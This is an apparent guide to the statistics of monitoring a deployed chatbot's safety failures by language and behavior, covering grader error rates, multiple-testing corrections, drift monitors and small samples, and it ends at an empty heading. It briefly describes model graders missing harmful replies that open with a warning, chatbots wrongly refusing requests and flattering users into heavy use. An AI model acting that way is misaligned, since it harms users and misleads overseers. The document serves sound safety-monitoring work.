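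Adjusting for a factor can hide a real harm when that factor is part of how the harm happens. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models as hate speech detectors. The models seemed to flag harmless statements about some groups more often than about others. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences in which only the group's name changed, most of that difference disappeared. The extra false flags came from reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group use among themselves in solidarity, which the test set contained for only some of the groups. This difference in content counts as case mix, but people who use these words do have more of their harmless messages flagged, and adjusting for it would make them appear to be treated like everyone else.

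The same thing can happen with difficulty. If a question about medication is "hard" only because the chatbot's Portuguese medical vocabulary is poor, adjusting for difficulty hides a real fault in the chatbot. Teams should adjust for what users want, such as help with tax law rather than a birthday poem, and be wary of adjusting for how they express it. They also shouldn't adjust for anything the chatbot influences, such as the length of the conversation, for the reason the insulin trial illustrated. Showing the raw and adjusted rates side by side lets a reviewer see how much of a gap depends on the adjustment.

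### When the grader makes different mistakes in different languages

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% in both German and Hindi, and the grader catches 90% of real failures in both. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations in German and 2% in Hindi. A week's 2,000 conversations in each language contain 10 real failures, of which the grader catches nine. It also flags about 20 harmless German conversations and 40 harmless Hindi ones. The dashboard therefore shows a failure rate of 1.4% for German and 2.4% for Hindi. That gap is twice the true failure rate, even though the chatbot fails equally often in both languages.

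Grading errors can also hide a gap between groups. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to ten small language models. The models were right 19.8 percentage points more often when the question was in English than when it was in Hindi. A model grader accepted many wrong answers, and its scores would have shown a difference of 3.8 points. On another set of questions, the grader marked the same share of answers correct as human reviewers did for English and Korean, but its share was 11.3 points lower than theirs for Chinese and 14.0 points lower for Hindi. This second comparison used about 50 answers per language, each rated by one person, so some of the variation may come from the reviewers.

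Government AI safety institutes ran a larger comparison, testing two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted it.

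The accuracy of purpose-built safety classifiers also varies by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard, an open moderation model trained in 17 languages, on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults. It missed 0.7% of them in English, 15.9% in Arabic and 40% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and PolyGuard's makers built it to judge chatbot requests rather than hate speech, so its error rates in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

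The evidence on dialect is more mixed. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that an emotion-recognition model had a false-positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on 60 language varieties, mostly with machine-generated dialect. Accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in the standard variety by only about four points on average, but the models agreed with human ratings just half the time.

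High overall accuracy doesn't rule out such differences. All four models that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) above 95%. But two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly lists sex did not close the gap.

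Raw agreement with people is even less informative when failures are rare. In the running example, a grader that called every conversation harmless would agree with a perfect human reviewer 99.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six models grade the same responses in six languages. On one set of mostly advice questions, a grader's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. But its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, because it called nearly everything safe.

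A team therefore needs to know the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag) in each language. Few researchers check these figures. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports a search that found 650 computational-linguistics papers on model graders, only 33 of which used them in multilingual or low-resource settings.

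### Correcting the rate

If the team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backward from the flagged share to the true rate. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and from harmless conversations that it gets wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and set out for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

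true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Hindi, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%. The German figures also give 0.5%, so the correction removes the false gap.

The team has to estimate specificity from conversations that people have labeled, and rare failures require a very large number of them. With 500 harmless Hindi conversations, the estimated 2% false-flag rate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate the team is trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take nearly 20,000 harmless conversations.

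Measuring the grader only in German and using the result everywhere would give a corrected rate of 1.6% for Hindi, more than three times the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration for two AI models can also badly distort a comparison between them. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a grader that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and a comparison using shared calibration favored the worse model with high confidence. Dividing by a small number also magnifies every other error, so the correction is least dependable for the weakest graders.

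If the grader flags nothing, no correction can put an upper limit on the true failure rate without human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for automated transaction agents that recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported a 0% failure rate on one batch.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation doesn't require the team to know the grader's error rates. People label a random sample of the cell's conversations, the grader labels the same sample and a much larger one, and the team combines the results:

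estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the small sample)

Suppose people read 1,000 Hindi conversations and find six failures, or 0.6%. The grader flags 2.7% of those conversations but only 2.44% of the large sample. The small sample's failure rate is therefore probably a little higher than usual, so the estimate should come down. With λ = 0.18, the adjusted estimate is 0.6% + 0.18 × (2.44% − 2.7%), or about 0.55%. The grader's false flags appear in both samples and cancel on average, so they don't bias the result.

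The weight λ determines how far to trust the grader, and the team can choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. At the error rates assumed for Hindi, the best value is about 0.18, and even unlimited machine labels reduce the variance by only 16%. A thousand human labels then give the precision of about 1,200. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance four times as large as with the human labels alone. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, a thousand human labels would give the precision of almost 3,800. The method's stated uncertainty always accounts for a poor grader's errors, but such a grader adds little information. Covering a whole grid also takes a lot of labeling, because a thousand human-labeled conversations in each of 40 segments comes to 40,000, even if reviewers check all 25 behaviors at once.

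When failures are rare, reviewers can save work by first reading all of the roughly 49 Hindi conversations that the grader flags in a week and throwing out the 40 or so false alarms. This removes the artificial gap between Hindi and German, but it can't recover the failures that the grader missed. Any difference in the grader's sensitivity between the two languages would therefore remain, and reviewers would still need a random sample of unflagged conversations to find it.

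Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to repeated checks. Their null hypothesis is that the average failure rate since monitoring began has never exceeded the baseline by more than a tolerance margin. Each new batch includes some human labels and many machine labels. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the running average exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus the margin. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, however inaccurate the machine labels are.

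This protection against false alarms delays the detection of real failures. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library that includes the method, describes simulations in which a model grades 100 conversations a week and people review 20 of them. The alarm threshold is a 30% rate of invented facts. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, an ordinary weekly test gave four false alarms and the monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the true rate began climbing after week 15. The ordinary test first went off in week 10, before anything had changed. The monitor went off in week 38, when the true rate had reached about 55%, even though its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. GLIDE's *Monitors* explains part of the delay. The running average includes every past week, so a long good record slows the response to a new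 failure. Averaging only recent weeks makes the monitor more sensitive.

### One user with dozens of failures

Every calculation so far has treated conversations as independent, as Dolin and colleagues do within each period. But the same person may come back many times with the same problem. If a gamer's combat statistics cause the grader to record failures by mistake, that one person can add dozens of them in a week and turn the cell red.

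Statisticians measure the effect of such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which they increase the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar one user's conversations are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations all have the same outcome. If 400 users have five conversations each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the 2,000 conversations are only as informative as 2,000 / 1.4, or about 1,430, independent ones. The average healthy cell still has 10 failures, but the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 3.7. Under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for clumped counts, the chance of reaching the alert threshold of 16 rises from 4.9% to about 8%. Across 980 healthy cells,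 this raises the number of false alarms from 48 to 78 a week.

Uneven use makes this much worse. When users have different numbers of conversations, m becomes the sum of the squares of those numbers divided by their total. If one person has 200 of the 2,000 conversations and 1,800 others have one each, m is (200² + 1,800) / 2,000, or 20.9. With the same ρ, the design effect is about 3, so one heavy user reduces the information in the cell by about two-thirds.

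The usual remedy is to treat the user as the unit. A team can calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole users at random, with all their conversations, and measuring how much the rate varies between draws. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this approach to peer reviews, drawing whole papers instead of individual comparisons between reviewers. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling whole clusters to estimate how large a gap chance would produce.

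A simpler option is to grade at most one conversation per user each week. This makes the counts close to independent, but it changes the dashboard's measure from the share of conversations that fail to something closer to the average user's risk. That may be an improvement for wrongful refusals, but flattery that draws people into talking to a chatbot all day may mostly harm heavy users, and the cap would give each of them no more weight than someone who visited once.

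## Correcting for many cells at once

Even with fair comparisons and accurate grading, running so many tests produces false alarms, about 48 a week in the grid of 1,000 cells. Statisticians reduce them by making each test stricter. Their methods differ in how strict they are and in which error rate they limit.

### Four methods on one list

Suppose a team tests ten cells and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below the usual 0.05. The table shows the threshold that each of four methods sets for those six, with a check mark where the method flags the cell. The other four cells have p-values above 0.1, and no method flags them.

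| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.005 ✓ | 0.0017 ✓ |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0056 ✓ | 0.010 ✓ | 0.0034 ✓ |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 ✓ | 0.015 ✓ | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 ✓ | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 ✓ | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

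Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with ten cells, a cell is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.005. If all ten cells are healthy, each has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.05. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the expected number, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. This holds no matter how the cells are related, because expected values add even when the tests aren't independent.

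Holm's method starts with the same threshold but then divides 0.05 by nine, eight and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% under any dependence among the p-values. When it first flags a healthy cell, every cell it flagged earlier was truly bad, so all h healthy cells were still on the list and the divisor was at least h. A mistake therefore requires at least one healthy cell to have a p-value of 0.05/h or less, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method never flags fewer cells than Bonferroni's, and here it flags one more.

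Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate together with a method for controlling it. The method looks for the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most

k × α / m

where m is the number of tests and α is the target rate, then flags that cell and every cell ranked above it. Here k is 5. The fourth cell turns red even though its p-value of 0.021 misses its own threshold of 0.020. If the team flags everything up to 0.024, ten healthy cells would produce 0.24 false alarms on average. The team has five alerts, and 0.24 is 4.8% of five, which is within the 5% target. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, note that the false discovery rate equals the family-wise rate when every cell is healthy and is smaller otherwise.

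### When cells overlap

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid however much the segments overlap. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg method's guarantee holds not only for independent tests but also under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this condition requires that a low p-value in a healthy cell never make low p-values elsewhere less likely.

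Overlapping segments often meet this condition. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that with large samples the method works for groups that overlap in any way, as long as the outcome is yes-or-no and the team compares each group with a target it knew in advance. A fixed limit of 1% qualifies, but the average of the other 39 segments doesn't, because a bad week for German speakers raises that average and makes the Korean segment look better. The rates of different behaviors can also move in opposite directions, because a chatbot that wrongly refuses a request can't give out dangerous instructions in the same reply.

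With 1,000 cells and a 5% target, the worst possible dependence between tests can raise the false discovery rate to 37%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction prevents this by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 1,000. These stricter thresholds can eliminate nearly all discoveries. On one published list of p-values, *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) reports 88 discoveries with the Benjamini–Hochberg method and only one with the correction, and calls that result "both poor and unwarranted."

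For most dashboards, the uncorrected method is the better choice. Cherian and Candès tested it on census data, including two comparisons that broke their assumptions, and the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% target. One reason is that most healthy groups were well inside the tolerance. A grid of cells that all sit exactly at their normal rate would have less of this margin.

### The cost in a grid of 1,000

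In the running example, Bonferroni's significance threshold is 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. A healthy cell has a 0.000047 probability of reaching 25 failures, so the alert threshold rises from 16 failures to 25. The chance of catching a doubled failure rate drops from about 84% to about 16%. Holm's method makes no practical difference, because after three alerts it divides 0.05 by 997 instead of 1,000.

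| Method | Alert at | True alerts a week (20 bad cells) | False alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% per test | 16 failures | 17 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | about 22 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | about 26 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 25 | 3 | 0.05 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold moves with the data. At 22 failures, 1,000 healthy cells would produce 0.7 false alarms on average. That is acceptable among eight alerts, but it would be far too many among one or two. The more cells are truly bad, the more alerts there are to absorb a given number of false ones, and the lower the threshold can go:

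| Truly bad cells | Typical threshold | Share of bad cells caught | False alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 failures | 16% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 22 failures | 36% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 20 failures | 53% | 3 |

The same failure count can therefore trigger an alert in a cell one week but not the next, depending on the other cells. A cell with 21 failures would usually get an alert if a faulty update had damaged 100 others, but not in a week with few failures elsewhere. This is reasonable if trouble in some cells makes trouble in others more likely. However, adding a block of cells with known failures also makes false alarms in unrelated cells more likely.

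The method is slightly stricter than it needs to be, because the rate it achieves is the target multiplied by the share of healthy cells. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, uses this slack to build a method that never flags fewer cells and needs no stronger assumptions. In the new method, very small p-values make it easier to flag larger ones. On a dataset of 4,919 tests with a 10% target, the new method raised the number of discoveries from 1,728 to 1,856. But Goeman also proves that it gains almost nothing when the number of alerts is below the square root of the number of tests, which is about 32 for this grid. A team with eight alerts in an ordinary week would see little if any benefit, though it might see some after an update that broke hundreds of cells.

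### Measuring evidence with e-values

An e-value is another measure of evidence against the assumption that a cell is healthy. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the cell is healthy, so a healthy cell has at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more.

One way to get an e-value is to divide the probability of the observed count under a doubled rate by its probability under the normal rate. For x failures in a typical cell, this comes to 2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰, which is 3 for 16 failures, 48 for 20 and 762 for 24. This e-value is also the factor by which the count multiplies the odds that the cell is bad.

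Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-values. For m cells and a target false discovery rate of α, their version, e-BH, finds the largest k for which at least k cells have an e-value of m/(kα) or more, and flags those k cells. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between cells, with no correction. When e-BH flags k cells, each healthy one among them adds 1/k to the false share of the alerts. Its e-value must be at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/m times its e-value. Each healthy cell's expected e-value is at most 1, and there are at most m healthy cells, so the expected false share, which is the false discovery rate, is at most α.

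With only a single week's counts, this protection makes bad cells much harder to detect. With a 10% target and 1,000 cells, a lone alert needs an e-value of 10,000, which takes 28 failures. In the running example, e-BH would catch fewer than two of the 20 bad cells on average, which is worse than Bonferroni. E-values are more useful when evidence accumulates over weeks, because a team can multiply the e-values from independent weeks and the product is still an e-value.

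Some of the lost power is recoverable. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, replace the separate requirement for each cell with a requirement on averages. Their method can flag a set of cells R if every possible group of cells A satisfies

average e-value in A ≥ (number of cells in both A and R) / (α × number of cells in R)

Suppose three cells have e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and the target is 5%. The e-BH procedure flags the first two but not the third, which would need 20. The new method flags all three. It requires only 6.7 for the third cell alone, an average of 13.3 for any pair, and an average of 20 for all three together. The third cell has 11, the weakest pair averages 25, and the three together average 36.7. The same idea improves on the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, again without extra assumptions.

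### Testing broad groups before narrow ones

Many segments belong to a larger family, as Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian do. A team can test the family first and test its members only if the family fails. Each test gets a share of the 5% proportional to the number of cells it covers. A family of four cells in the grid of 1,000 gets 0.05 × 4/1,000, or 0.0002, and a single cell gets Bonferroni's 0.00005.

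This controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. A false alarm has to start either in a family whose members are all healthy or in a healthy cell inside a family with a real failure. These starting points don't overlap, so their shares of the error budget add up to at most 5%.

The approach works well when related segments fail together. The four languages would normally have 40 failures between them, and the family turns red at 65. If the rate doubles in all four, the family test catches it about 96% of the time, compared with 16% for each cell alone. But if the rate doubles only in Portuguese, the family averages 50 failures and reaches 65 only about 2% of the time. In the other 98%, the team never tests the Portuguese cell on its own. Testing everything from the top down would therefore hide the narrow failures that the grid is meant to find. A team can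 avoid this by splitting its error budget equally between families and individual cells.

### Spending more of the budget on dangerous failures

Behaviors also differ in how much harm a missed failure does. The simplest adjustment is to divide the 5% allowed error probability unequally. If five of the 25 behaviors are dangerous, giving their 200 cells half of the 5% lowers their threshold from 25 failures to 24 and raises the threshold for the other 800 cells to 26. The chance of catching a doubled rate rises only from 16% to 21% for the dangerous behaviors, and falls to 11% for the rest. The gain is small because, far out in the tail, even a large change in the allowed error probability moves the threshold by only a failure or two.

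Setting a different error rate for each level of severity is more effective. The team could put the 200 dangerous cells on a separate list and allow half of the alerts on that list to be false. If four of the 200 are bad, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is then about 19 failures, which catches roughly 60% of cells whose failure rate has doubled. This would also produce one or two false alarms a week.

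### When the list keeps growing

A dashboard's list of tests has no end, because the team tests every cell each week and keeps adding segments and behaviors. The Benjamini–Hochberg method needs all the p-values before it can set a threshold. *Online* methods, such as those in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), handle each test as it arrives.

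They do this by reserving part of the error budget for every future test. A method called LOND flags test number t if its p-value is at most

α × γₜ × (alerts so far + 1)

where the team fixes the shares γₜ in advance and they add up to at most 1. If the shares shrink in proportion to 1/t² and α is 5%, the first test gets a threshold of 0.03. The hundredth gets 0.000003 if there have been no alerts, and ten times that after nine alerts. Shares that shrink more slowly are kinder to later tests but leave less for the early ones.

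Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, present methods that can flag an old test later, once new alerts have relaxed its threshold, but never withdraw an alert. This suits a team that acts on alerts, since reversing a fix takes time and money, while a late discovery is still useful.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new data has dropped by more than a set margin. For continuous monitoring, an appendix recommends the simpler approach of reapplying the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all the tests so far, or to a rolling window of recent data. It does not prove that either version works.

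If the team fixes a date in advance, the tests run by that date can be treated as an ordinary list, and the usual guarantee applies to the cells that are red on that date. It does not cover alerts that appeared earlier and have since disappeared. Suppose the smallest of ten p-values is 0.004 and the rest are large. With a 5% target, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.005, so that cell turns red. After ten more tests with large p-values, the threshold falls to 0.0025 and the alert disappears, but the team may already have rolled back an update in response.

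A team that acts on the first alert it sees has a much higher error rate than its target. If all 1,000 cells stay healthy for a year and the team reapplies the method every week with a 10% target, the chance of seeing an alert in any one week is at most 10%. But the chance of a new alert is about 10% in the first week, 5% in the second and 3.3% in the third, and the sum of these chances grows without limit. Within a year the chance of at least one false alarm can exceed one in three, and eventually a false alarm is almost certain.

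The growing list also makes new failures harder to detect. By week 52 it contains 52,000 tests, and if there have been no other alerts, a cell needs 29 failures in a week to turn red, compared with 25 at the start.

Online methods with fixed shares limit the first problem, but the limit may be higher than the team expects. Fischer and colleagues prove that if a team stops whenever it likes, the false discovery rate of their p-value method is at most α(1 + ln(1/α)), which is 33% for a 10% target. They also show that no better formula is possible in general, even for independent tests. Their e-value method keeps the rate within the target under any dependence between tests. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) caution in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that reapplying e-BH is not always safe when a team updates each cell's e-value as data arrive. It is safe if the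 cells' data streams are independent or satisfy a certain causal condition.

*Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (Fisher, 2021) gives a method, with a proof, for controlling the false discovery rate over a rolling window. The team makes a preliminary decision on each test immediately and can revise it until a preset deadline. The method controls the false discovery rate at every stage and under any dependence between the tests, even if the team decides along the way when to stop.

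Pouget and colleagues also use the null hypothesis that accuracy has dropped too far, which suits certifying that a segment is healthy. A false discovery is therefore a bad model that passes the test, so limiting false discoveries does not limit false alarms.

### Groups that nobody named beforehand

Some failures affect groups that no existing segment covers, such as older Portuguese speakers asking about medication. Software can search for these groups, called slices, by combining recorded features and looking for the highest failure rate. Ten features with four values each define 40 groups based on a single feature, but combining up to three features at a time gives 40 + 720 + 7,680 = 8,440 groups.

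The worst of 8,440 groups will look terrible even if it is no different from the rest, as with the birth signs in the aspirin trial. Its p-value will often be around 1 in 8,000. The number of tests to correct for therefore includes every group the software could have reported, not just the one it did.

Bonferroni's method can account for the search, but a slice that normally has ten failures would then need 28 to be flagged, and it would reach 28 only 5% of the time if its failure rate doubled. The method also treats overlapping slices as separate chances for error. A scan statistic instead repeats the whole search on data in which nothing is wrong. Epidemiologists use scan statistics to look for disease clusters on a map. For a chatbot, the team would shuffle the failure labels among conversations, run the same search, and record how bad the worst slice looks. After 999 shuffles, the worst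 slice in the real data is significant at the 5% level if it ranks among the top 50 of the 1,000 results. The comparison accounts for overlap because the shuffled data contain the same overlapping slices.

Cherian and Candès use a related technique to give every group a confidence bound at once. They repeatedly resample the data and record the largest deviation of any group's estimate from its original value, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate. The 95th percentile of these deviations determines the margin of error, which is wide for small groups. The bounds can cover infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range, so an analyst can pick out any of them after seeing the data.

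Cherian and Candès also applied their methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had found that the tool wrongly labeled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. Among African-American defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young. The method also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race, so a search by race alone would have missed the pattern by age.

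These guarantees hold exactly only with large samples. In one simulation that allowed a 10% chance of any false certificate, the actual rate was 14.5% with 100 data points and 9.5% with 1,600. Safety dashboards track much rarer outcomes than those in COMPAS, and a slice with one or two expected failures is far from a large sample.

For a search over unlimited combinations, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data. The software searches one half for suspicious slices, and the team tests only those slices on the other half. Suppose the search flags ten slices. A slice with 2,000 conversations has 1,000 left for the test, with five failures expected, and needs 13 to pass Bonferroni's threshold for ten tests. If the slice's true failure rate is double the expected rate, it reaches 13 failures 21% of the time. Testing all 8,440 slices on the full data would catch the same doubling 5% of the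 time. The search must also flag the right slice in the first half, so the overall chance of catching the problem is lower than 21%.

### Rothman's case against adjustment

Some epidemiologists think that researchers shouldn't make these corrections at all. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that reducing false alarms means missing more real effects. He also objects that adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, while science assumes that nature follows regular laws. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests someone ran, and recommends describing the tests and the reasons for them instead of adjusting.

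Rothman is right that adjustment misses real failures, and in the running example Bonferroni's method misses 17 of the 20 bad cells. But adjustment doesn't require assuming that every cell is healthy, because Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when some of the effects are real. The method also tests each hypothesis separately. Critics have compared it to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal, but Frane points out in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods* that this describes a single overall test.

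Whether chance is a good first explanation depends on the setting. An epidemiologist testing a few well-motivated hypotheses may have good reason to expect real effects. But in a grid where 98% of the cells are healthy, chance accounts for 48 of the 65 unadjusted alerts.

The objection about other tests is harder to dismiss. A cell with 20 failures has an e-value of 48 whether the team tests ten cells or 10,000, so the evidence from that cell doesn't change. But the prior probability falls when a team adds thousands of cells it has no particular reason to suspect, just as it does when investigators keep adding subgroups to a trial. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accounts for this indirectly, through the number of small p-values, while multilevel models do so directly by estimating all the cells together.

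The right threshold also depends on what the alert triggers. Rothman was writing about published studies, where readers can weigh an unadjusted result against everything else they know. If a red cell automatically shuts down a feature, nobody can weigh the result first, so the test needs a threshold close to Bonferroni's. If an alert only prompts a reviewer to read the 16 conversations behind it, and the behavior is dangerous, an unadjusted test may well be worth the extra reading.

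## Estimating failure rates in small cells

Most calculations so far have assumed 2,000 graded conversations in each cell, but some segments are far smaller. Suppose a developer has only 60 conversations a week with Icelandic speakers. At the normal failure rate of 0.5%, this cell averages 0.3 failures a week, and the chance of none is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%. If the rate doubles, 55% of weeks will still have no failures. Even at 3%, six times the normal rate, 16% of weeks will have none.

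### What a clean record shows

If a cell's true failure rate is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When none of n conversations fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 conversations, the rule gives 5% and the exact formula gives 4.9%, so a week with 60 conversations and no failures doesn't rule out a failure rate nearly ten times the normal one.

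Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in each report.

Lowering the limit to 0.5% would take 600 conversations without a failure, or ten weeks of Icelandic traffic. But a healthy cell averages three failures in 600 conversations, so it has only a 5% chance of having none. Showing that the rate is below 1% is more realistic. A healthy cell needs about 1,900 conversations, or 32 weeks of traffic, to have an 80% chance of passing that test.

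The upper limit is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the failure rate. A team that ranked cells by it would rate a cell with no failures in 60 conversations (upper limit 5%) as worse than one with 60 failures in 2,000 (upper limit about 4%). *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent, and that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. For example, the limits for ten cells with no failures in 60 conversations allow three failures each, or 30 in total, but the limit for all 600 conversations together allows only three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about the risk to form a best estimate, because deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions.

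A similar calculation gives the amount of data needed to detect a real failure. To detect a failure rate that has risen to r times its normal level, a cell needs enough conversations to produce this many failures when healthy:

expected failures = (z_α + z_β)² / (4(√r − 1)²)

Here z_α is 1.64 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The 4 appears because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its average. For a doubled rate, the formula gives nine expected failures, so the cell needs 9 / 0.005 = 1,800 conversations, or 30 weeks. At Bonferroni's threshold for 1,000 cells, it would need about 6,500, or more than two years. Large increases are much easier to find, and an exact calculation gives about 340 conversations for a quadrupled rate, or six weeks.

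### Why the usual error bars fail

The most familiar confidence interval for a rate relies on the normal distribution, the bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. With no failures, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if the team were certain that the chatbot never fails. With one failure in 60, the interval runs from −1.6% to 4.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The interval is much less reliable when failures are rare. A healthy cell with 60 conversations has no failures in 74% of weeks. In those weeks the interval contains only zero, so it includes the true failure rate in at most 26% of weeks.

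Significance tests based on the bell curve go wrong too. Two failures where 0.3 are expected is 3.1 standard deviations above average, which would normally mean a p-value of about 0.001. An exact test adds up the binomial probabilities instead:

P(2 or more failures in 60) = 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ − 60 × 0.005 × 0.995⁵⁹ ≈ 0.037

The bell curve approximation gives a p-value about 40 times too small. Among 1,000 healthy cells this size, about 37 would have two or more failures in a typical week, and the approximation would treat each as a one-in-a-thousand event. Bonferroni's method and Benjamini and Hochberg's both rely on accurate p-values, so neither can correct this error.

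One better interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. For two failures in 60, it runs from 0.4% to 11.5%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary and prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well in small samples. For the same data, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 11.4%, so it would exclude the normal rate of 0.5%. But a healthy cell has two or more failures in 3.7% of weeks, and a 95% interval should lie entirely above the true rate in only 2.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore the safer choice for alerts about rare failures.

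### The top and bottom of every ranking

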